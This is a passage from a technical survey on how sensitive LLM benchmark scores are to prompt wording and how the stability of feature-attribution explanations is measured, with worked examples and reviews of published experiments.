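| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

These figures somewhat overstate the effect of a typical change, because the lowest of several scores would be below the original score by chance alone. Still, damaging individual words lowered every model's accuracy by a similar amount, regardless of model size. Adding quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt affected the smallest model in the table much more than the others. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, so a leaderboard can depend on details of the prompt unrelated to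 ability.

Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it more accurate but only slightly less sensitive to word-level changes. The average loss from three such changes fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines changes in the output score itself in 50 open models. Larger models were less sensitive, as were models fine-tuned on example answers and models that use all their parameters for every token. Worked examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. The way a model generates text may also matter. Diffusion language models can fill in several tokens at once, and *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) reports that doing so makes their outputs differ more between nearly identical prompts.

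### Sensitivity caused by scoring

Some of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. Log-likelihood scoring, a common method for multiple-choice tests, compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options and counts the most probable one as the answer, without using the text the model writes. If a template leads the model to begin with a phrase such as "The correct answer is", the probabilities at the first token may reveal little about which option it would choose. Rigid text matching has a similar weakness, because it rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form.

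In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models on six tests with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the option labels. They scored the results both by the usual methods and with a second language model, which compared each written answer with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 28 percentage points under log-likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the second model as the judge. Switching to the second model also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics test whose matching software already recognised equivalent expressions, results were almost equally stable under both scoring methods.

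Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their evidence is good for average accuracy under reasonable templates, but weaker for single answers. When people marked the answers to a sample of questions, 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some of the 12 templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this rose to 48%. As with repeated sampling, changes in opposite directions can cancel in the average. *Say It Another Way* (2025) also found that averages over many paraphrases can hide large effects of particular kinds of rewording.

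The results of Romanou and colleagues are compatible with this. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of seven of their eight models by about one point at most. Typos and stray characters, which Hua and colleagues did not test, caused the larger losses. However, both studies used a language model to write the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that such rewording may make a question easier by standardising its language.

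A language model used as a judge may also be sensitive to the wording of its own instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this with 25 judges on 880 items. In one pair of instructions, the first asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the second asked whether the same statement was "accurate". They also repeated each wording to measure the judge's ordinary inconsistency. After subtracting this, they found that rewording reduced agreement by 5.7 percentage points for judgements of fact and by 18.1 points for ratings of a summary's coherence from one to five. Hua and colleagues needed their judge to decide whether an answer matches a known solution, which is closer to a judgement of fact, and they also checked their judge against people.

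### Separating wording from chance

Running each prompt more than once matters because a model that samples its tokens can change its answer even when the wording stays the same. Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in correctness to the prompt for most open models, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. But they ran each prompt only once, so these shares include any random variation between runs, and they describe the shares as upper bounds.

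To separate the two, a tester can ask one question in K wordings and collect n answers to each. Let V_within be the variance among answers to the same wording, averaged over the wordings, and V_means the variance of the K average scores. Even if the wording had no effect, the averages would differ by chance, with a variance of about V_within / n. The variance due to wording is therefore roughly

V_wording = V_means − V_within / n

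Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 9, 7, 7 and 5 out of 10 attempts with four different wordings. Chance could explain most of this spread. The variance between the four success rates, V_means, is 0.0267. The average variance within a wording, V_within, is 0.211, so with 10 attempts per wording, chance alone would produce a variance of 0.211/10 = 0.0211 between the rates. That leaves 0.0056 for the wording, about a fifth of the observed variance, and with so few answers the true value could easily be zero. If the same percentages came from 100 attempts per wording, chance would account for only 0.0019. The remaining 0.0248 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, which is good evidence that the wording matters.

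The drop in a model's consistency when the wording changes can be misleading if the model is already very inconsistent on identical wording. In the coherence task of Bellibatlu and colleagues, Claude Haiku's judgments matched on 99.8% of items when the wording was the same and on 79.2% when it differed, a drop of 20.6 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped only 5.4 points, from 67.0% to 61.6%, so it appears more robust to rewording, but it had much less agreement to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about a judge whose judgments match less than 90% of the time on identical wording.

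Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 answers per combination of model and prompt. How much the prompt mattered depended on what was measured. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and repeated sampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained only 4% and sampling 34%. However, 36% is too high an estimate of sensitivity to wording alone, because only four of the prompts were minor variations. Others gave new instructions, such as to adopt a creative persona.

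Repeatedly asking a question in several wordings can also help identify unreliable answers. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence before each question and compared 30 answers with and without such additions. Answers that shifted less were more often correct. On arithmetic word problems, this measure ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 92% of the time, compared with 86% for a measure based on repeating the original question. On statistics questions, the figures were 60% and 58%, little better than guessing.

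Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found that sampling across paraphrases gives a better estimate of a model's uncertainty than sampling from one prompt, without reducing accuracy. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) used 1.7 million queries to rate the quality of journal articles and found that averaging the scores from equivalent prompts improved the ratings.

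Many tests of explanations edit the input and check whether the output changes. Sensitivity to wording also makes these tests harder to interpret. If removing a word changes the answer, the word may have been important, or the model may have reacted to the edit itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should account for prompt sensitivity as a separate source of variation.

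## How is the stability of an explanation measured?

Most measures of stability compare two explanations and express the difference as a number. Suppose a model has three features, and moving the input by a distance of 0.1 changes its attribution from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Depending on the measure, this explanation counts as completely unstable, perfectly stable or somewhere in between.

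### Distance between explanations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and search for the largest ratio near the input. If e(x) is the explanation at x, their local Lipschitz estimate is

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂

where x′ ranges over all inputs within a distance ε of x, and ‖·‖₂ is ordinary straight-line distance. In the example, the attribution moves by √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, so the ratio for this pair is 0.42 / 0.1 ≈ 4.2. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set ε to 0.1 and let a search algorithm compute up to 200 explanations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. For categorical data, where a tiny numerical change means nothing, they compare each record only with similar real records. They give no ideal value for the ratio and use it only to compare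 methods.

The ratio has two weaknesses. It depends on the scale of the attributions, so doubling every attribution doubles the ratio. It can also grow without limit as the inputs get closer together. For the two patients with readings (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), the gradient of the larger-reading network changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The explanations are 1.41 apart and the inputs are 0.0141 apart, which gives a ratio of 100. If each patient's two readings differed by 0.001 instead of 0.01, the ratio would be 1,000.

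Randomness in an explanation method can also inflate the ratio of explanation change to input change. If two LIME runs on the same input give explanations that differ by 0.05, a difference of that size between inputs 0.001 apart gives a ratio of 50, even though the input change didn't cause it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found LIME and similar methods less stable than gradient-based ones, and part of that gap may come from variation between runs.

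Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their maximum sensitivity is

S(x) = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖

over all x′ within a radius r of x. For the two patients it is 1.41 however close their readings are, and it is always finite if the attributions are bounded. A tester can estimate it by drawing random points within the radius and keeping the largest change. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses a radius of 0.1 and 50 points. With thousands of features, an estimate from so few random points may be far below the true maximum.

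The same paper rescales each attribution to length one, so that methods with different scales can be compared, and then records the largest change in any single feature. In the example this gives 0.44, while the straight-line distance between the same rescaled attributions is 0.63. Published values are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same radius, scaling and distance measure.

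*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) also defines an average sensitivity, which replaces the maximum with the mean over random nearby inputs. The average is more useful for estimating the effect of ordinary noise, while the maximum is more useful for estimating what an attacker could achieve.

### Ranking and overlap

People often read an attribution as a ranking, so many studies compare only the order of the features. Spearman's rank correlation is

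ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the number of places feature i has moved and n is the number of features. In the example two features move by one place, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Kendall's correlation looks at pairs of features instead. Two of the three pairs keep their order and one reverses. The usual formula subtracts the reversed pairs and gives (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, but *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) defines it as the share of pairs that keep their order, which is 0.67.

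Top-k overlap is even simpler. It is the number of features that rank in the top k in both explanations, divided by k. In the example, the top two features have swapped places, so the top-1 overlap is 0 and the top-2 overlap is 1.

The table compares the original swap with two other changes. The input moves by 0.1 in each case. In the tiny swap, the attribution goes from (0.35, 0.34, 0.31) to (0.34, 0.35, 0.31). In the doubling, it goes from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (1.2, 0.6, 0.2). Pearson correlation, in the last row, measures how closely the two sets of values follow a straight line.

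| Measure | Original swap | Tiny swap | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz ratio | 4.2 | 0.14 | 6.8 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.29 | 0.88 | 1 |

Rank correlation and overlap give the same score to the original swap and the tiny one, even though hardly anyone would care about the tiny one. None of the correlations detects the doubling, which is a problem if the attributions are supposed to add up to the model's output.

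Images cause a further difficulty because neighbouring pixels usually show the same thing. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) point out that top-k overlap penalises an attribution that shifts by a pixel or two, even if it still highlights the same object. Under this measure, random noise could look as damaging as a deliberate attack on the explanation. They therefore also count a pixel as matching if it lies next to one of the top pixels in the other explanation. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, this change raised the measured overlap of the top 100 pixels after an attack from about 40% to over 90%.

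Some of that increase would occur by chance, because an MNIST image has only 784 pixels. Two sets of 100 pixels chosen at random would overlap by about 13% under the strict rule but about 70% under the tolerant one. Real attributions are more clustered, which lowers the chance overlap under the tolerant rule, but a tolerant score should still be reported alongside it.

### Repeated runs

To measure re-run variance, a tester computes the explanation R times. If e₁ to e_R are the explanations and ē is their average, the variance is

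V = Σ ‖eᵣ − ē‖² / (R − 1)

Other papers report a similarity instead. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* generates ten explanations of the same prediction and averages the Pearson correlation between them. Neither measure detects an error that recurs in every explanation, and both are uninformative for methods without a random step, such as integrated gradients.

A single variance doesn't tell a user which parts of the ranking to believe. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, address this by estimating a separate distribution of scores for each feature from 50 runs. They then measure how little the distributions p and q of two features overlap:

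d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top-ranked features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold, here 0.9.

If both distributions are bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, their averages must be about 2.7σ apart for the distance to reach 0.9. Suppose the three features in the example have average scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 over many runs, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first two averages are 3σ apart, which gives a distance of 0.93, and the second and third are 2σ apart, which gives 0.81. The explanation is therefore 2-stable, and a single run is not a reliable basis for ranking the second feature above the third. The average of 50 runs would be much more reliable, because the standard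 error of the difference between two features would be only about 0.02, a tenth of the gap between the second and third.

Conti and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, DiCE (which searches for altered inputs that change the prediction) and a generator of random scores on four tabular datasets with 50 records each. For a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, SHAP was at least as k-stable as LIME on every record in two of the datasets, on 96% in the third and on 74% in the fourth. In the first two, SHAP's sample was so large that every run gave practically the same values, so its perfect score there reflects the sample size as well as the method. DiCE was often about as k-stable as the random scores.

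A low k can reflect a tie between features rather than a fault. When two features have the same Shapley value, as in the product x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), the distributions of their estimates will overlap even if the sampling method is accurate, so their ranking will be unstable.

### Splitting the variance

When a model's output is also random, an explanation can vary because the output changed or because the explanation method gave a different result for the same output. The law of total variance separates the two. Let m be the average attribution for a given output, and v the variance of the method's attributions for that output. Then

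total variance = variance of m across outputs + average of v

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. A feature's average attribution is 0.6 when the answer is A and 0.2 when it is B, and the method's own variance is 0.01 in both cases. The overall average is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. The part from changing outputs is

0.7 × (0.6 − 0.48)² + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.48)² = 0.0336

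Adding the method's variance of 0.01 gives a total of 0.0436. About 77% of this (0.0336) comes from the output and would remain even if the method had no randomness.

To estimate the split, a tester must explain each sampled output more than once. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the same law to a model with randomly drawn parameters, so the model takes the place of the output. It runs LIME only once per sampled model, which is enough to estimate the total variance but not its two parts. With n explanations per output, the tester should subtract about v/n from the variance of the per-output averages, as with prompt wordings.

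The share of variance from each source also depends on how explanations are scored, so a finding that one source dominates applies only to the score used. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) studies automated interpretability, in which a language model describes what parts of another model respond to and software scores the descriptions. It divides the variance of these scores among sources including the text collection, the random draw and paraphrasing. For the model Apertus-8B, paraphrasing explained 5% of the variance under the simulation scoring method and 57% (95% confidence interval 38 to 80%) under the fuzzing method.

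### Propagating known noise

Sometimes the size of the noise is known in advance, for example from a sensor's specifications. The effect on the explanation can then be calculated without repeated sampling, provided that the explanation changes almost linearly over the range of the noise. Let J be the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each attribution changes with each input feature. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, which holds the variance of each feature's noise and the degree to which the features vary together. The covariance matrix of the explanation is then approximately

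J Σ Jᵀ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The same formula works for noise in the model's parameters if J contains the rates of change with respect to the parameters.

For the product x₁ × x₂, with zero for an absent feature, both Shapley values are x₁x₂/2. At (1, 1), each changes at a rate of 1/2 with each input, so every entry of J is 1/2. If each input has independent noise with variance σ², every entry of J Σ Jᵀ is σ²/2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 therefore gives each attribution a standard deviation of about 0.014. The off-diagonal entries are as large as the diagonal ones, so the two attributions rise and fall together, and neither becomes larger than the other. A summary that adds up only the variances omits this information.

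Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, compared this approximation with simulations that added random noise and recomputed the explanation each time. They tested five attribution methods on two small neural networks, one that classified MNIST digits and one that predicted cars' fuel consumption. When they added noise to the last layer's parameters, the approximation matched the simulations for every method.

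The approximation worked less well for noise in the input. It held on both tasks for occlusion, which covers parts of the input and records how the output changes. It also held for integrated gradients on the car data, but it failed on MNIST for all four methods that use gradients. The formula predicts that the variance of the explanation shrinks with the variance of the noise, but in the simulations the explanation's variance stayed just as high even when the noise was tiny. This effect disappeared when Chiaburu and colleagues removed the ReLU units from the network.

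The larger-reading network, built from ReLU units, shows how this can happen. If a patient's two readings are both exactly 1.00, any noise makes one reading larger. The gradient becomes (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, so each entry has a variance of 0.25 however small the noise is. MNIST images may lie on similar boundaries because they contain large areas of identical black pixels, but the experiment did not test this.

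The approximation can also underestimate the variance. At (1.00, 0.99) the gradient is (1, 0), and it stays the same under very small changes, so J is zero and the predicted variance is zero. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each reading would reverse their order, and therefore the gradient, about 24% of the time. On the car data, both the approximation and the simulations gave zero variance for plain gradients under small noise. This result is correct for that noise level, but it doesn't show whether the gradient changes at a boundary slightly further away.

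J can take a lot of computation, because the usual numerical method needs one extra explanation for each input feature. The same J then works for every noise level, whereas simulations must be rerun for each one. A few simulations at the expected noise level are a sensible check before relying on the formula.

### A reliability index

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proposes a common score, the Explanation Reliability Index, for several kinds of ordinary change. It starts from four axioms. An explanation should change little under small input noise, treat a duplicated feature consistently, evolve smoothly as the model is updated, and withstand small shifts in the data. For each kind of change, the paper computes the drift Δ, the average distance between the explanations before and after, and converts it into

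ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

A score of 1 means no change. If the swap in the example were typical, Δ would be 0.42 and the score would be 0.70. Multiplying all the attributions by ten would lower the score to 0.19, so the index depends on scale just as the distances used to compute it do.

The paper tests the index on several datasets, including brain recordings, movement data and Norwegian electricity demand. Under input noise, integrated gradients had a drift of almost exactly 1 on these three, which gives a score of about 0.5. Its drift from one time step to the next varied much more, from 0.003 on the movement data to 0.95 on the electricity data.

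Some of the results are hard to interpret. MCIR, a method that accounts for dependence between features, has a perfect score everywhere, but according to the paper its drift is zero by construction. The entries for two statistical baselines are not drifts. One drift for SHAP is −0.29, which is impossible for an average of distances. On the brain recordings, random attributions had a lower drift over time than integrated gradients (0.004 against 0.024). Separating the four kinds of change is useful, but these figures do not support a ranking of explanation methods.

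The most informative experiment compares the index with usefulness, measured by how well the highest-ranked features predict the target. A constant explanation had a perfect score of 1.00 for stability over time, but its top features predicted nothing. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value scored only 0.21, but its top features accounted for 87% of the variance in the target. The paper concludes that reliability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. Its figures support only the claim that reliability is not sufficient, since the more useful explanation had the much lower score.

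### The constant explanation

The main objection to all these measures is that an explanation can score perfectly even if it does not depend on the model. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation has the lowest possible maximum sensitivity. It also has a Lipschitz ratio of zero and no variance between runs. Conti and colleagues concede that it has the highest possible k-stability if the constants differ from one another.

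One reply is to report stability together with faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues measure the latter by infidelity, which compares the change in output that an attribution predicts with the actual change. For an attribution φ and a random change I that is subtracted from the input, it is the average of

(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

where I · φ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and adds the results. Take f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), and let I set one of the two features to zero, each with probability 1/2. The output falls by 3 or by 1. The attribution (3, 1) predicts both changes exactly and has an infidelity of 0. A constant explanation of (1, 1) is wrong by 2 in the first case and correct in the second, so its infidelity is (4 + 0)/2 = 2.

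Yeh and colleagues also tested whether explanations with lower infidelity are more useful to people. They trained one model to classify pictures by the image alone and another by the caption alone, then asked 16 people to tell from an explanation which of the two a model used. People were right 88% of the time with the explanation that had the lowest infidelity and 47% with plain gradients, about the same as guessing. However, the test favoured the first explanation, because the input changes used to compute it removed exactly the half of the picture that held the image or the caption.

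Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation is much more sensitive to the input than the model is, its infidelity must be high for some nearby input. Extreme instability is therefore evidence against an explanation, but infidelity and sensitivity can still favour different methods. On ImageNet, the explanation with the lowest infidelity, 0.04, also had the highest maximum sensitivity, 1.33. The choice of I also matters. Sarpong and Commey note that small random changes test the response to noise, while changes to a few features test what happens when those features are removed.

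Another reply is to scale the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should change when the model behaves differently. Their relative output stability is the largest value of

‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

over nearby inputs with the same label, where h is the model's scores before they become probabilities. The division by e(x) is done feature by feature, and a small constant replaces the denominator if the scores barely change. In the example, the attributions change by 50%, 100% and 0%, which gives a numerator of 1.12. If the scores moved by 0.5, the result is 2.2. If they moved by only 0.01, it is 112. Dividing by each attribution makes the measure erratic for unimportant features, since a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as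 a change of 900%.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, compare explanations only for similar images that the model scores similarly. They computed their measure for an accurate and an inaccurate model on each of three image datasets. An older sensitivity measure ranked the attribution methods differently for the two models, placing integrated gradients last for the accurate CIFAR-10 model and fourth for the inaccurate one. The new measure gave the same ranking for both. This suggests that the new measure depends less on how well the model was trained, but it doesn't show that the ranking is right.

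Scaling by the output avoids penalizing explanations for faithfully following a changeable model. But a constant explanation still has a numerator of zero, so it would still come first in the ranking of Kiourti and colleagues. Only a separate test of faithfulness excludes it. In their experiments, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input was the second most robust but had the lowest fidelity. Yeh and colleagues had found that the same kind of averaging improved both robustness and faithfulness, but they measured faithfulness differently.

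How stable an explanation should be also depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that someone debugging a model needs to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. But someone using the model to learn about the world may want an explanation that is more stable than the model itself.

For the two patients, measures based on the model's output give a different result from those based on its internal activations. The network returns 1.00 for both patients, so any change in the explanation counts as severe instability under relative output stability. Agarwal and colleagues also propose a version that divides by the change in the model's internal activations. The activation of the unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂) falls from 0.01 to zero between the patients, a change of 100%, so a large change in the explanation counts as much less unstable under this version.

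## Why can a small input change alter the explanation but not the prediction?

The network returns the larger of two readings, so it gives patients A = (1.00, 0.99) and B = (0.99, 1.00) the same score of 1.00. Their readings are only 0.014 apart. The table shows how four attribution methods explain the two scores. The last three methods use zero as the baseline or as the value of an absent reading. The last column is the Lipschitz ratio, the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input.

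| Method | Patient A | Patient B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| Integrated gradients | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) | 100 |
| Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 1 |
| Occlusion | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) | 1 |

The gradient is the slope of the score, and the score follows whichever reading is larger and ignores the other.

Integrated gradients average the slopes along a line from the baseline to the input, but with a baseline of (0, 0) the averaging does not soften this switch. Every point on the line to A has the form (1.00α, 0.99α), where the first reading is larger, so the gradient is (1, 0) all the way and the attributions are 1.00 × 1 and 0.99 × 0. The line to B lies entirely on the other side of the diagonal x1 = x2, where the network switches, so the attributions reverse. The reversal is complete because the baseline lies on that diagonal.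 With a baseline of (0, 0.5), the line to A crosses the diagonal just before its end and the line to B never reaches it, so the attributions change only from (0.020, 0.480) to (0, 0.500).

Shapley values use outputs instead of slopes. For patient A, the first reading adds 1.00 if it is included first and 0.01 if it is included second, when it raises the score from 0.99 to 1.00. The average is 0.505. The second reading adds 0.99 if it is included first and nothing if it is included second, so its average is 0.495. All the outputs in this calculation change by at most 0.01 between the patients, so the Shapley values can't change much either. The ranking still reverses, and software that shows only the most important feature would show a different reading for each patient.

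With occlusion, removing A's first reading lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.99, and removing the second has no effect. The attributions are therefore (0.01, 0) for A and (0, 0.01) for the other patient, which is a tiny difference. But many programs rescale attributions to add up to one, which turns these into (1, 0) and (0, 1) and makes occlusion as unstable as the gradient.

### Slopes can change faster than outputs

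The same thing happens in smooth functions that have no switch. For example, f = x1 + 50x2² has the gradient (1, 100x2), which is (1, 0) when x2 is zero. If x2 then rises by 0.01, the output rises by only 0.005, but the gradient becomes (1, 1), so the second feature now appears as important as the first.

For a small input change δ, the gradient changes by approximately

Hδ

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which give the rate at which each slope changes with each feature. The output changes by approximately

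∇f · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where ∇f is the gradient. If δ is at right angles to the gradient, the first term is zero. The second term contains δ twice, so making δ ten times smaller makes the change in output a hundred times smaller, while the change in the explanation becomes only ten times smaller.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel, can change in 150,528 independent directions. To a first approximation, keeping all 1,000 category scores of an ImageNet classifier fixed rules out at most 1,000 of these directions. The explanation may still change along the others, of which there are at least 149,528.

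Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, add an argument about the number of features. They consider a score g(w · x), which applies a curved function g to a weighted sum. Its gradient is g′(w · x) w, and a small change δ alters every attribution by the same proportion,

(w · δ) g″ / g′

In the worst case, w · δ equals ε‖w‖₁, as it does for a linear score. With many features, this can be far larger than the value of w · δ under random noise.

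This simple model leaves out the more troubling case, in which features change rank. In the model, every attribution changes by the same proportion, so their order stays the same, and attributions rescaled to add up to one don't change at all. Reordering features takes at least two units whose weights point in different directions. Ghorbani and colleagues show that in such networks, the input change that most affects the explanation is no longer the one that most affects the score. From measurements on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they conclude that the two changes can even be at right angles.

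A network of ReLU units is made of linear pieces. Inside each piece the gradient is constant and the Hessian is zero, so the formula Hδ predicts no change in the explanation. The explanation changes only at the boundaries between pieces, where a unit switches on or off. A unit that is barely on adds almost nothing to the output, but it adds its full weights to the gradient. At A, the unit ReLU(x1 − x2) contributes only 0.01 to the score of 1.00, but it adds (1, −1) to the gradient, which changes the (0, 1) from the other two units to (1, 0). At B the unit is off and contributes nothing to the score or the gradient. A large network has so many units that a small input change can switch many of them.

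### The geometry of equal outputs

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, describe the problem using the surface formed by all inputs with the same output. The gradient is always at right angles to this surface. If the surface bends sharply, a small move along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output.

With two readings, the surface is a line with a corner, made up of all the inputs that score 1.00. Along one edge, the first reading is 1.00 and the second is lower, and along the other edge the reverse is true. Patients A and B are on different edges, each 0.01 from the corner. Moving from A to B along the line covers a distance of 0.02 and turns the gradient by 90 degrees.

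Curvature measures how sharply a surface bends, and it is infinite at a corner. To get a finite limit, Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth version:

softplus(t) = log(1 + exp(βt)) / β

A large β gives a curve very close to ReLU, and a small β rounds off the corner. Let n be the gradient rescaled to length one, and p and q two nearby inputs with the same output. They prove that

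‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| d(p, q) ≤ βC d(p, q)

where λ is the largest curvature nearby, d(p, q) is the distance along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. The proof assumes that the gradient doesn't shrink to zero in this region and that the part of the surface near p is in one piece.

With softplus units, the larger-reading network's gradient at A is (1.00, 0.00) for β = 1,000, (0.73, 0.27) for β = 100 and (0.52, 0.48) for β = 10. At B the two numbers are reversed, so the explanations become more similar as β falls. Lowering β also changes the output, which is 1.06 for both patients at β = 10, so the steadier gradient is the gradient of a slightly different function.

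The distance between two inputs along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between them. Two images that look identical may therefore be far apart along the surface, and the theorem then allows their explanations to differ greatly. The theorem only sets an upper limit on that difference, so a sharply curved surface doesn't guarantee a large one.

The theorem covers only the gradient, but Dombrowski and colleagues also tested five other explanation methods, including integrated gradients. They changed images imperceptibly to make the explanation look the way they chose. In one example, the explanation of a dog picture was made to look like that of a cat picture, and in another it showed the sentence "this explanation was manipulated". They used 100 random ImageNet images per method with the network VGG-16, and got comparable results with three other networks. Every predicted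 label stayed the same, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

### Experiments on images

Ghorbani and colleagues showed that an explanation can change a lot while the label stays the same. They took 512 ImageNet images that a small network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly, and explained each prediction with gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (which compares a network's activations with those for a reference image). They then randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The labels stayed the same and the confidence hardly changed. But for all three methods, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 after the noise was added.

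Worst-case changes of the same size had a much larger effect, although integrated gradients was less affected than the other two methods. For one image that the network correctly labelled as a trailer truck, such a change moved the explanation from the truck to a cloud above it. CIFAR-10 images, which are much smaller, were less vulnerable than ImageNet images. This fits the argument about the number of features, though the two experiments also used different networks.

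An overlap near 30% under random noise makes the change in the explanation seem larger than it looks in a picture. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 224 by 224 image would have only about 2% in common, so 30% is far above chance. Ghorbani and colleagues also note that random noise mainly changed small local areas and left the overall shape of the explanation largely intact.

Kamath and colleagues argue that pixel overlap penalises harmless shifts. They repeated the random-noise test with ResNet50, a larger network. The strict overlap was 38% for gradients, 26% for integrated gradients and 29% for DeepLIFT. When they also counted near misses of up to three pixels, the figures rose to 79%, 71% and 76%. As with the MNIST digits, chance could explain part of the rise, because a thousand scattered pixels, each with a three-pixel margin, cover about 60% of the image.

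They also asked people to compare the explanations from before and after a change to the image, and report that 70% of the answers agreed with the tolerant measure. This is weak support, because three different answers counted as agreement: that the two explanations looked the same, that they differed but both suited the image, and that the later one was better. Only a preference for the original explanation counted for the strict measure.

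Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found two nearly identical dog pictures that a network classified as a bull mastiff with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, yet the saliency maps were strikingly different. They had searched for the input change that would most disrupt the explanation, so such large differences may not be typical.

Small input changes can also alter explanations from influence functions, which estimate which training examples most affected a prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues tested them on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, using a classifier that was 97.5% accurate. After a worst-case change of size 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images were still in the top five, and the influence scores before and after were practically uncorrelated. In one case, the network became more confident that a picture showed a sunflower, but the most influential training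 images were now pink and red roses. Random noise of about size 10 had much less effect, leaving a rank correlation of 0.8. Like saliency maps, influence functions are vulnerable because they depend on a gradient that changes with the input, in this case the gradient with respect to the network's parameters.

### Medical images and newer networks

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on photographs of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They used four convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and four transformers, a newer type of network also used in language models. One test made worst-case changes to pixel values that kept the label the same, with each change limited to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Three others used lower contrast, JPEG compression and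 speckle noise, which are defects that occur in practice.

The table gives some of the results for skin lesions. The score is a standard measure of how similar two pictures look, with 1 meaning the explanations are identical. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, Grad-CAM++ computes a coarse heat map from a late layer, and AttnLRP and LibraGrad are methods for transformers.

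| Network and method | Worst-case change | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| ResNet50, Grad-CAM++ | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| ViT (transformer), AttnLRP | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| ViT (transformer), LibraGrad | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

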